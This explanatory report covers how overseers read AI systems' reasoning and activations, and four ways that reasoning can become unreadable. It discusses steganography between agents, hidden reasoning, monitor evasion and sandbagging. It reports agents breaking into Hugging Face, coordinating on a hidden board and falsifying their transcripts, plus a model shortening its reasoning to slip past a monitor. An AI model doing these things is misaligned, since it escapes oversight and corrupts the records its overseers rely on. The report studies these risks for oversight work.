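# Overseeing AI systems whose internal language people cannot learn

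## What overseers read, and four ways it can become unreadable

AI oversight means finding out what an AI system is doing and whether it behaves as intended. The overseer is the person or team who makes that judgement, and the monitored model is the AI model they watch. Much of the work is reading. The most capable systems today are language models, which take in and produce text, and many of them write out their reasoning before they answer or act. An overseer can read that reasoning, look for signs of a mistake or a forbidden plan, and step in.

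The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research organisation that tests new AI models before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, many of the properties monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. If overseers can no longer read a system directly, they will need a person, a method or another model to translate what it produces into language they understand. This raises the question of what overseers may conclude about a system they have read only in translation.

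### How a language model turns text into numbers and back

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. It first replaces every token with a fixed list of numbers. These lists then pass through a series of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, the model recalculates every token's list, drawing on the lists of the tokens before it. The word "bank" starts with the same list in "river bank" and "savings bank", but after a few layers the lists differ because "river" and "savings" have changed them. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

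An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one piece of text. In a large model, the list contains thousands of numbers. Training adjusts the model to improve its output, and the activations take whatever form helps, so no engineer chooses what the numbers stand for. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which introduces a method for describing activations in English, likens them to neural activity in a brain. Activations hold the content of the model's processing, but people cannot easily decode them.

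A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Given 48 × 37, a model might write that 48 × 30 is 1,440, that 48 × 7 is 336, and that the sum is 1,776. Writing these steps helps the model as well as the reader, because information moves only upwards through the layers within a single pass. In the standard design, a result that emerges near the top can return to the bottom only as a written token, so a long enough series of steps has to go through the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases much of its case for reading the CoT on this fact. However, the design does not guarantee that a person will understand the tokens.

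Activations never appear in the output, but a developer who runs the model can record them. The simplest tool for using such a record is the linear probe, a classifier that looks for one chosen property. Suppose an overseer wants to know when a model is processing a text as a test and not as real work. They collect some hundreds of texts that are plainly tests and as many that are plainly not, run the model on all of them, and save the activations from one layer. A standard fitting procedure then finds a weight for each position in the list, along with an offset, so that the sum

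score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

comes out high for the tests and low for the rest. Here the h's are the numbers in the activation, the w's are the weights and b is the offset. With only three numbers, an activation of (2, −1, 0.5), weights of (1.5, 0.5, −2) and an offset of −0.5 give 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1. A standard formula converts that score into a probability of about 73 per cent.

The sum takes so little computation that a probe can run on every token as the model writes. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the company's probes that detect reward hacking in real time. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it. According to Jordan Taylor, lead author of UK AISI's report *Loss of Oversight* (2026), developers are starting to use linear probes in some production systems,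 while more advanced ways of reading activations remain experimental. A probe can detect only what someone thought to look for and had labelled examples of. A high probe score shows only that an activation resembles the positive examples, and the resemblance may come from something else those examples share, such as their length.

### What there is to read, and when

Overseers can draw on three channels. The first, and at present the richest, is the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that reading it for signs of misbehaviour can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. The second is messages between systems. Companies now set several AI agents to work on one job, and the agents pass tasks, results and instructions to each other, still mostly in text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that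 even when every message is legible, the planning behind a decision may be scattered over several agents and handoffs, so that no single log contains all of it. The third is the model's internal states, or activations.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds external actions to this list. They belong in any full account of oversight, but they raise few problems of language. If an agent has deleted a file, the overseer can tell without a translator that the file is gone, but may need one to learn why the agent deleted it.

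People do only a small part of the reading. A monitor is a person or model that reads evidence about a model and flags problems. Developers now typically give this job to another advanced model, as UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes. One monitor at OpenAI, running on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed the company's internal coding agents within 30 minutes of each session ending. It covered tens of millions of runs in five months and passed only the problematic ones to human staff, according to miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*.

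How an overseer can use a channel depends on when they read it. In an audit before release, they can choose the inputs, repeat them with small changes, and spend days or weeks studying the results. An auditor who doubts a translation can put the model in a new situation and see whether the translated text predicts what it does. But the model may recognise the test and behave differently. Monitoring happens while the system is doing real tasks, and a monitor meant to block a harmful action has to decide before the action takes effect, which leaves no time to double-check a doubtful phrase.

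People investigating an incident have to work from whatever records exist. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) recounts that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff to investigate, with a contractor from the safety research organisation Redwood Research. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) lists their resources as six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' written reasoning and the message board. They could not question the main model involved, and their published findings do not use its activations. The written record was also suspect, because the agents had looked into ways of editing their own transcripts.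 METR found successful small-scale falsification in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out better attempts that it had missed.

The same incident shows how much timing matters. OpenAI stated that its CoT monitor, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. If the company's own estimate is right, a monitor that read plain English in July would have done more good than anything the investigators could do in August.

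### Four kinds of unreadability

Researchers do not always mean the same thing when they call an AI unreadable. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a proposed taxonomy, gives the example of "neuralese", which some people use for long chains of computation that loop through activations without producing text, and others use for an alien language made of ordinary tokens. The difference matters because a remedy for one does nothing for the other. An AI can become unreadable in at least four separate ways.

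In the mildest of the four, the model expresses familiar ideas in an unfamiliar code. For example, early in training, the reasoning of a model that negotiates with suppliers might include the sentence "this supplier raised the price after we had agreed". Months later, the model could be writing "tol brann" every time it would have written that sentence, and nowhere else. Any buyer already knows the idea; only the wording is strange, and the overseer can see that. The overseer needs a dictionary. To make one, they gather the passages that contain "tol brann", compare the circumstances, propose a meaning, and check whether it predicts the model's behaviour the next time the phrase appears.

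Agents can also hide meaning in ordinary text, which is called steganography, and the overseer gets no warning that they have missed something. Suppose a warehouse agent sends stock reports to a purchasing agent, and writes "roughly 400 boxes" to tell it to delay an order and "about 400 boxes" to tell it to go ahead. The overseer understands both sentences but misses the instruction. A dictionary doesn't help, because the overseer has no reason to look up "roughly". To test for hidden content, the overseer can reword each report without changing its plain meaning, pass on the new version, and see whether the orders change. If they change consistently, the original wording was carrying something extra. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that monitoring can itself push agents towards secret codes when the overseer's constraints conflict with the agents' objectives.

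A model may also do the relevant work without writing any of it down. For example, a model that schedules safety inspections for a group of factories might compute somewhere in its layers which site manager complains least about a late inspection, then put that manager's factory last. In its reasoning text, it writes "Site D last, to shorten the drive". That order does shorten the drive, but the calculation that decided it never passed through the text. The sentence contains no code, and paraphrasing it would not change the schedule. The overseer needs an activation reader, a method that turns activations into text. A linear probe would work only if the overseer already suspected something about managers and complaints.

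How much work a model can do out of sight depends partly on its design. Google DeepMind measures this by the longest path through the model's computation that does not pass through a readable bottleneck, such as a written token. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on that measure. A design with recurrent depth, which runs the same layers several times before writing a word, makes the path longer. Training matters too. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they grow more capable, based on two indirect measures that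 the company calls imperfect.

Finally, a model may use concepts that people lack. Imagine a model that uses sound recordings of water pumps to predict which pumps will fail. It sorts the recordings into two groups, and this division predicts failures very well. Engineers can look up which group each recording is in, but no word they have and no short description they try reproduces the division. An activation reader might output "slight grinding" because that is the nearest English phrase, even if it fits only half the recordings in the group. A better translation into existing words would not be enough, so the engineers would need to learn the concept by listening to several hundred sorted recordings until they could sort new ones as the model does. They might then coin a name for what they had learned to hear. It is unclear how often such concepts occur. Taylor reports that the 25 experts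 UK AISI interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about both their extent and their impact.

These failures can occur together, and some are easier to notice than others. A page of "tol brann" at least prompts an overseer to ask what it means. The stock report and the inspection schedule both read smoothly, so fluent English in a log is weak evidence that the overseer has understood the system. A missing concept can also go unnoticed when an activation reader substitutes a familiar phrase for it.

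### Unlearnable by anyone, or not in the time available

A system's internal language can be unlearnable in the strong sense that no person could learn it, however long they studied, or in the weaker sense that the people responsible cannot learn it before they have to decide.

Little evidence supports the stronger claim that people could never learn such a language. A model can use its own unfamiliar code, and the code's regularities are in the record for anyone to study. The same is true of a hidden code that one agent sends and another acts on. A failed attempt to decode either shows only that one method did not work. Philosophers have long argued over whether a language that nobody could translate even in part would count as a language. The claim is most plausible when a model uses concepts that people lack. A distinction that depends on a thousand small cues at once might be too much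 for human memory and attention, in which case more lessons would not help.

The weaker claim is already true in some places, even for text in plain English. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who have to process AI agents' intermediate steps faster than they can meaningfully review them. The OpenAI monitor covered "tens of millions" of runs in five months, and even the low end, twenty million, comes to about 130,000 a day. A person who spent ten minutes on each would get through 48 in a working day, so the company would need some 2,700 readers on duty every day of the week. If the three investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had divided the transcripts evenly and read every one themselves, each would have had about 72 to read per day, with no time to learn a code first.

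Developers and regulators can ease a shortage of time by training more readers, building better tools, postponing a release, or keeping one version of a model in service long enough to make a dictionary worth compiling. If a dictionary takes four months to compile and a new model that uses language differently arrives every three, the release schedule makes the language unlearnable in practice. No change of schedule would help with a concept that humans cannot grasp, so the overseer would have to check what the system does instead. Even a language that people can learn will probably have few human readers. If only a handful of specialists master it, the officials who approve a release, or the board that has to answer for an accident, would depend on the specialists' translation much as they would on a machine's.

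## Measuring how much of the reasoning reaches the text, and keeping it there

Before anyone translates a model's reasoning, an auditor needs to know how much of it the model writes down. Careful reading can reveal most of the reasoning if nearly all of it passes through the text. But if half of it happens only inside the model's layers, even a perfect reading of the text will miss that half, and the auditor would do better to study the model's activations or behavior.

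### Why the text can be informative

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's reasoning appears in its text. A long enough series of steps cannot fit into one pass through the model's layers, so the model needs the text to carry them out. Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

Each reason covers a different kind of misbehaviour. Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program that fails a test, and it could simply delete the test. Deciding to do so takes little reasoning. If the agent writes "deleting the test would be quicker", the overseer learns of it only because the agent has a habit of writing such thoughts down, and a model without that habit would have left nothing to read. If the agent also has to get the deletion past four automatic checks, and every change that satisfies one check makes another fail, the problem might take an engineer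 a day. An agent that cannot do that much reasoning in its layers has to put some of it into text, even if the text reveals what it is doing.

Necessity is the more reliable reason for a model to write out its reasoning, because it does not depend on what the model is inclined to reveal. But it guarantees only that some text exists, and that text may leave out the part that matters. A bookkeeping agent that skims money from its accounts has to write out long sums, just as an honest one does. The dishonest agent's only extra thought is where to send the skimmed money, which is short enough to leave unwritten.

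### How hard a problem a model can solve without writing

To test whether a model needs to write out its reasoning, researchers have it answer problems immediately, without a chain of thought (CoT). They estimate how long each problem would take a skilled person, then find the problem length at which the model succeeds half the time. They call this length the model's time horizon without CoT. The minutes measure how hard a problem is for a person, not the model's response time.

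No collection has problems of every length, so the researchers fit a curve through the results. It has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and s sets how steeply success falls as problems get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* applied this method to 43 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) from different fields. It estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about three minutes, and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

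The figures jumped with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's safety document for the release, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reports that UK AISI tested the model on mathematics problems and estimated a horizon of about 30 minutes. The institute added that it had little time for testing and that the figure might have been inflated by contamination, meaning that some of the problems, or similar ones, were in the training data and the model could recall solutions without working them out. The institute's estimate in December was higher. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model the institute had tested earlier got past about 6. At one doubling a year, going from 6 minutes to 40 would take nearly three years. These figures apply only to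 GPT-6 Astra, so an auditor of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, would have to measure again.

In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a second team gave Astra 37 benchmarks from the suite behind GPT-5.5's three-minute figure. They told the model to begin its response with the answer, and confirmed that it had used no hidden reasoning tokens. Astra got at least 98 per cent right on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few failures for the method to show where the curve should bend. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the plain fit gave a horizon of two and a half hours with no useful upper limit.

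To bring the curve down, the team added ten imaginary benchmarks of problems that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The horizon fell to about 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had mastered gave about 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it discards the model's best results. The team judges the horizon to be 15 to 40 minutes. One reader objected that the estimate depended mostly on the imaginary failures. The team answered that Astra already fails many short puzzles, so it would not be surprising if it scored nothing on a few very long benchmarks. With only three imaginary benchmarks, of 4, 8 and 16 hours, the estimate is 43 minutes, with a range from 10 minutes to five hours.

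The objection is good, and no single number from this exercise is very reliable. GPT-5.5's range was also wide, from under a minute to about an hour. Comparing the two models on the same questions is more convincing.

| Questions answered with no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Harder pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
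| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

The team used a different prompt for Astra and allowed it only one attempt per question, compared with eight for GPT-5.5, but these differences are unlikely to explain a rise from 1 to 55 per cent. Many of the largest gains came on tasks that need several steps in sequence. The argument from necessity depends on these tasks, because they were supposed to force a model to write out its reasoning.

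The shape of the curve matters as much as the horizon, because success falls gradually as problems get longer. With the team's fitted values, h = 18.7 minutes and s = 0.55, Astra fails a fifth of the problems that take a person 90 seconds and solves about a fifth of those that take three hours. An overseer therefore can't assume that every task beyond the horizon will leave a written trace.

A long text also doesn't prove that the reasoning is in it. When the team appended the numbers from 1 to 500 to each competition problem, Astra's score rose by about 12 percentage points, to nearly 90 per cent. The numbers contain no mathematical reasoning, but they give the model extra tokens, and its layers can do more computation at each one before it has to answer. The effect was small or absent on most of the other benchmarks the team tried, and the extra tokens lowered Astra's score on one of them.

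Contamination can make the measured horizon too long, and sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, can make it too short. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag when instructed to, in ways that evaded even monitors designed to catch it.

Readers of the second team's estimate disagreed about what it means for oversight. One argued that even four minutes is enough for a person to decide to escape and pick a harmless-looking first step, and that a model on a long job can plan this way repeatedly. Another thought that, if developers were competent, 15 to 60 minutes would not be enough to evade good monitors or plan far ahead, but found the trend extremely worrying. Who is right depends on whether a model can work out a dangerous plan in short, separate pieces without ever writing down what connects them, which a time horizon measured on single questions cannot show.

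### Whether a model can choose what its reasoning shows

The second reason for trusting the text, habit, needs a different test. This one measures CoT controllability, which is how well a model can shape its reasoning text on instruction. For example, a tester might ask a model to solve a problem about trains without mentioning speed in its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI reported results for 13 reasoning models. The share of reasoning texts that obeyed such instructions ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 per cent across the models. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. OpenAI considered these results good news, because a model that cannot control its reasoning when asked may be equally unable to disguise it from a monitor.

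Six months later, the encouraging result no longer held. In reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI found that Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, two earlier OpenAI models.

OpenAI compares texts of similar length because each extra sentence gives a model another chance to break its instructions. If a model had a 61 per cent chance of obeying through each thousand tokens, independent of the rest, its chance of obeying through ten thousand would be less than 1 per cent. In practice, failures are not so independent. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra had step-by-step guidance for a forbidden side task and kept the task out of its reasoning for up to roughly 10,000 tokens. Beyond that length, its success rate fell quickly. UK AISI's December results show a similar pattern. 凤凰网 reports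 that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, but still struggle to keep doing so when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. Long tasks therefore remain easier to oversee than short ones.

UK AISI found that models can leave things out of their reasoning under explicit instructions, but it gave no figures for ordinary use, so the finding doesn't establish whether they tend to do so otherwise. OpenAI's tests come a little closer to ordinary conditions. When Astra was doing something wrong and had only the information that a monitor would read its reasoning, it shortened that reasoning disproportionately and occasionally got past a monitor that saw only the reasoning. The monitor OpenAI uses in practice, which also sees the model's actions, remained reliable.

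Two other observations suggest that this habit is weakening. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote during a test that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, according to 凤凰网, and a model that expects to be read may write with that reader in mind. OpenAI found that asking Astra to be easier to monitor did not help, so an overseer cannot get fuller reasoning just by asking for it. The detection rate was, however, lower when Astra was asked to be harder to monitor than when it was asked to be easier to monitor.

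### Scoring what a monitor can find out

Time horizons and controllability are indirect evidence. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* tests more directly, by giving a monitor the reasoning text, asking it about the model's behaviour, and comparing its response with the known answer. It uses three types of test. In an intervention test, researchers change the model's behaviour, for instance by adding a wrong hint to a question, and check whether the monitor can detect that the hint had an effect. In a process test, the problem can be solved in only a few ways, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to determine whether the finished work has a certain property, such as containing a reward hack.

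OpenAI calculates the score by multiplying two rates. The true positive rate is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent runs that it lets through. A monitor that flags 90 per cent of bad runs and lets through 80 per cent of innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A more cautious monitor that flags only half of the bad runs but lets through 99 per cent of the innocent ones scores 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495.

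Multiplying the share of bad runs caught by the share of innocent runs passed prevents a monitor from scoring well without telling the two apart. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it passes no innocent runs, and one that flags nothing scores zero because it catches no bad ones. A monitor that flags a random fraction p of all runs scores p × (1 − p), which is at most 0.25, so a monitor that scores near 0.25 may be doing no better than random flagging.

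The monitor with the higher score is not always more useful, because the product of the two rates ignores how rare misbehaviour is. If a thousand runs in a million are bad, the monitor with a score of 0.72 catches 900 of them and raises 199,800 false alarms. The monitor with a score just under 0.50 catches 500 and raises 9,990 false alarms. A company with 20 reviewers might only be able to use the second. Before accepting the product, an auditor should ask for both rates and an estimate of how common misbehaviour is.

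The score also depends on the monitor, since a better one, or a weak one with more computation, can raise it without any change to the model. A model's answers also vary from run to run, so in an intervention test some changes that look like effects of the hint are due to chance. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of OpenAI's test sets, the code for the score, and a new filter for cases where this noise dominates. An outside auditor can now run many of the same tests instead of relying on the developer's summary.

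On these measures, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that most leading models are fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning is easier to monitor than shorter reasoning. Astra did worse than its predecessors. OpenAI attributes part of the fall to Astra using fewer tokens to reach an answer, which leaves less evidence. The company does not think Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, because a monitor looking for secret mathematical side tasks always found them. OpenAI also warned that further declines of this size would soon leave it much less confident in detecting many forms of misbehaviour.

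Google DeepMind has acknowledged a similar decline in Gemini 4 Argon, 凤凰网 reports.

### Recurrent depth, and the dispute over the cause

Early in September, the news site The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, which repeats some of a model's layers before it writes each token. Suppose a model has 60 layers and runs the middle 20 three times. Each token's list of numbers then goes through 20 + (3 × 20) + 20 = 100 steps, instead of 60, before the model writes the next token. With these extra steps, the model can take a line of reasoning further before any of it has to appear as text.

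The report caused alarm, partly because a developer can increase the number of repeats without adding layers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought that Astra's design might be the worst development for AI safety so far. His main fear was that a developer would next repeat the layers so many times that the model would hardly need text at all. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, the company's leading model in 2023. Some critics then withdrew their most serious interpretation but remained concerned about the direction of development. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to report changes of this kind.

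OpenAI believes that Astra became harder to monitor mainly because it became more capable, and that recurrent depth contributed little. Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 paper and then at OpenAI, found that controllability and the ability to work without CoT rose closely together over several generations of models. Pachocki added that models now reason in more complicated settings, where their reasoning mixes with messages to people, tools and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, and the supervision can affect the reasoning too.

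Critics have several reasons for doubt. The jump was much larger than the trend had suggested. Before Astra, the team behind the second estimate had expected horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade. In OpenAI's earlier models, controllability also fell during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, but in Astra it rose. More of the same training would not obviously turn a fall into a rise, so something else may have changed. On critics' reading of the results, the decline was concentrated in tests where the reasoning could count against the model, such as those on sabotage and destructive actions. Astra may also have learned from public discussion of how AI companies monitor reasoning, since training data could include a good deal of it by 2026.

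None of this refutes OpenAI. Tests also differ in how much written reasoning they require, which could explain some of the unevenness. The decline in Gemini 4 Argon, and Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without writing out its reasoning, suggest that the cause is not specific to OpenAI. But a correlation between capability and controllability can't show what the cause is, because Astra's size, design and training all changed together. A clean test would be to train two models that differ only in whether they repeat layers, and compare them at the same level of capability.

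If a particular training choice caused the fall, developers can find and undo it. But if OpenAI is right, more capable models will tend to be harder to read, and developers will have to give up some capability to slow the fall.

### What developers can do, and what it costs

There was still a good deal of oversight to preserve in the spring of 2026. In Taylor's personal view, published with UK AISI's May report, overseers could usually catch AIs that deliberately did bad things, either by reading the CoT or because the AIs admitted it. They could also usually find hidden goals that a model was aware of, using methods such as examining its internals or writing the first words of its reply and letting it continue. Taylor warned that this might be a temporarily easy period for oversight. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues expected the foundations of oversight to erode without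 effective intervention.

OpenAI's November study examined where a developer might intervene. It found that, of four influences on a model, two mostly affect what the model can do without writing, and the other two can increase the model's control over what it writes.

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, is the hardest to change. OpenAI tracked it through perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts:

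perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in a text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and raising that probability to one in four lowers the perplexity to 4. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without CoT. The main purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity, so a developer who stopped it early to limit reasoning without CoT would also make the model worse at everything else.

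Developers have more choice over architecture. Some design changes also improved reasoning without CoT, and a developer can decline to make them or can limit how many times a model repeats its layers. Such a limit gives up whatever performance the extra repeats would have added. If more repetition works better, a company that holds back alone will also lose ground to those that don't. Pachocki replied quickly to the reports about Astra partly to keep rivals from rushing into designs that nobody can monitor in the belief that OpenAI had already done so.

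Reinforcement learning can increase controllability, and the risk is clearest when the reward depends on the reasoning text. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 300 out of every 1,000 tasks and mentions it in its reasoning in 250 of those cases. The developer then trains the model with a penalty for every mention. The model might still take 300 shortcuts but mention only 100, so the number of unmentioned shortcuts would rise from 50 to 200. An overseer who counted only the mentions would wrongly conclude that the penalty had cut cheating by more than half.

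OpenAI once accidentally graded reasoning text during training, and published an investigation of the consequences. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concludes that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80 per cent of the additional concern about deploying the affected models. The reviewer still sees a small chance, tentatively 3 per cent, that the training taught the models not to mention aims such as seeking power. If it did, the models might be no more dangerous than before, but their overseers would have lost useful evidence.

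A developer can decide never to reward or penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, but this also has drawbacks. The developer gives up a convenient way of correcting bad reasoning and must accept text that may be rude, muddled or alarming. It must also make sure no reward affects the text indirectly, which is getting harder as models mix their reasoning with messages that do need supervision.

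The fourth influence in OpenAI's study, text written by other models, can also increase controllability. A developer could use less of this text or filter it, but would then need to find other training material and know which parts of the text cause the effect.

After training, the developer can still choose which model to run. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can be easier to monitor than a larger one that reasons briefly, but this takes more computation. If a large model needs 2,000 tokens for a job at 10 units of computation each, it uses 20,000 units. A small model that needs 15,000 tokens at 2 units each uses 30,000, takes longer, and gives the monitor more than seven times as much to read.

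Developers face a similar choice about memory. An agent that works for several days has to carry information between sessions, and the developer can make it keep notes in plain language or let it save lists of numbers. If only the notes carry over, any plan that lasts longer than one session has to be written in text that an overseer can read. Written notes are slower to produce and lose detail that the numbers would keep, so agents limited to them will do some jobs worse. The restriction also works only if the notes mean what they appear to mean.

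All of these measures depend on someone tracking the results. Redwood Research wants AI companies to track how much their models can do without CoT, and Korbak and colleagues ask developers to consider how their development decisions affect monitorability. Such tests take time that release schedules may not allow. UK AISI could not finish its tests of how well overseers could monitor Astra as an agent, so the system card does not include them. In the same document, OpenAI promises not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it does not put a number on the limit. Until it does, an outside auditor can report that monitorability has fallen but cannot tell whether OpenAI has broken its promise.

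## Reading reasoning text that has drifted away from ordinary English

A model can write down all the reasoning that a task needs in text that its overseer cannot follow. One fragment from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, reads "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Each word is in the dictionary, but the definitions don't explain the fragment. An overseer reading such text has to work out whether the odd words mean anything and, if so, what.

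### The odd vocabulary of o3

In September 2025, OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research published a study on training models not to scheme. Lead author Bronson Schoen and colleagues noticed that o3's reasoning kept using words such as "disclaim", "illusions", "overshadow", "vantage" and "marinade" where they made little sense, so they compared each word's frequency in the reasoning with its frequency in ordinary web text. "Overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in the reasoning, according to a reader discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay that disputes the idea that models are inventing languages. At that rate, a word that appears once in ten million words of web text would appear six times in every thousand words of reasoning.

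o3 used the odd words more often in answers to graduate-level science questions than in tests for scheming, so it did not use them only when concealing something. One sceptic in the discussion had thought researchers were publishing only the strangest text in every thousand, but withdrew the objection after seeing these figures.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, tracks another part of the vocabulary through training. They compared checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, on five tests of behaviour such as falsifying logs. Early checkpoints rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later ones used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whatever was grading or supervising the model from outside the test's scenario. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual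 review to spot these terms, which are harder to notice than a stray "overshadow".

Readers can easily misinterpret a familiar word in a model's reasoning, such as "Redwood". When METR tested GPT-5, it noted that the model sometimes recognised that it was in an evaluation but wrongly attributed the evaluation to Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that "Redwood" appeared in reasoning more often than "OpenAI", in connection with almost anything to do with AI safety or testing. The model may therefore have been using the name as a common noun, much as British people call any vacuum cleaner a hoover, rather than misidentifying who was testing it. These interpretations come from people who know the models well, but the post does not report how often independent readers arrived at the same meaning.

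The long repetitions seem to have a different origin. In the reader discussion, Schoen attributes them mostly to safety training, in which OpenAI trained o3 directly on examples of reasoning text. Before that stage, the reasoning had new terms with shifting meanings but far less repetition. An auditor who studied only the released model would see both and might dismiss the useful terms along with the repetitions.

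### How often reasoning is unreadable

Language mixing attracted attention before the odd vocabulary did. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first being trained on human-written examples. Its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. When DeepSeek rewarded the model for keeping to one language, the text became more readable but the model performed worse, as Sullivan and Koller recount in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026). They doubt that mixing counts as drift, since bilingual people do it too, and an overseer can look up a Chinese word in an ordinary dictionary.

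Jose's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, suggested that the problem was widespread. Jose had GPT-4o grade several models' reasoning for illegibility, and DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, did badly. In April 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the test in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, using the same code and the same 100 science questions, but ran R1 on a different company's servers.

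| DeepSeek-R1 | Jose's run | Repeat on another host |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score (higher is worse) | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Texts scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Both companies were supposed to be running the same model, so the first had probably set it up badly, and much of the gibberish was a technical fault. Jose was convinced and conceded that the evidence did not support some of the paper's claims. Jose still thinks a model may get some use out of text that people cannot read, even if it would do better with plain text. An auditor who finds gibberish should run the model on a second host before looking for a private language in the text.

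Using models to grade legibility also causes problems. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes limits of using a model as the judge, and Jose heard from readers that the grader had given high illegibility scores to text that was merely hard to follow. *CLORE* (2026), a paper on making reasoning more efficient, averages the verdicts of three judge models to reduce the effect of any one model's quirks. But its instructions tell the judges to count irrelevant digressions as illegible, so clear English on the wrong subject would score as badly as corrupted text. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures length, repetition and backtracking, and tests whether a weaker model can continue from a partial text. A model could improve on one of these measures and get worse on another.

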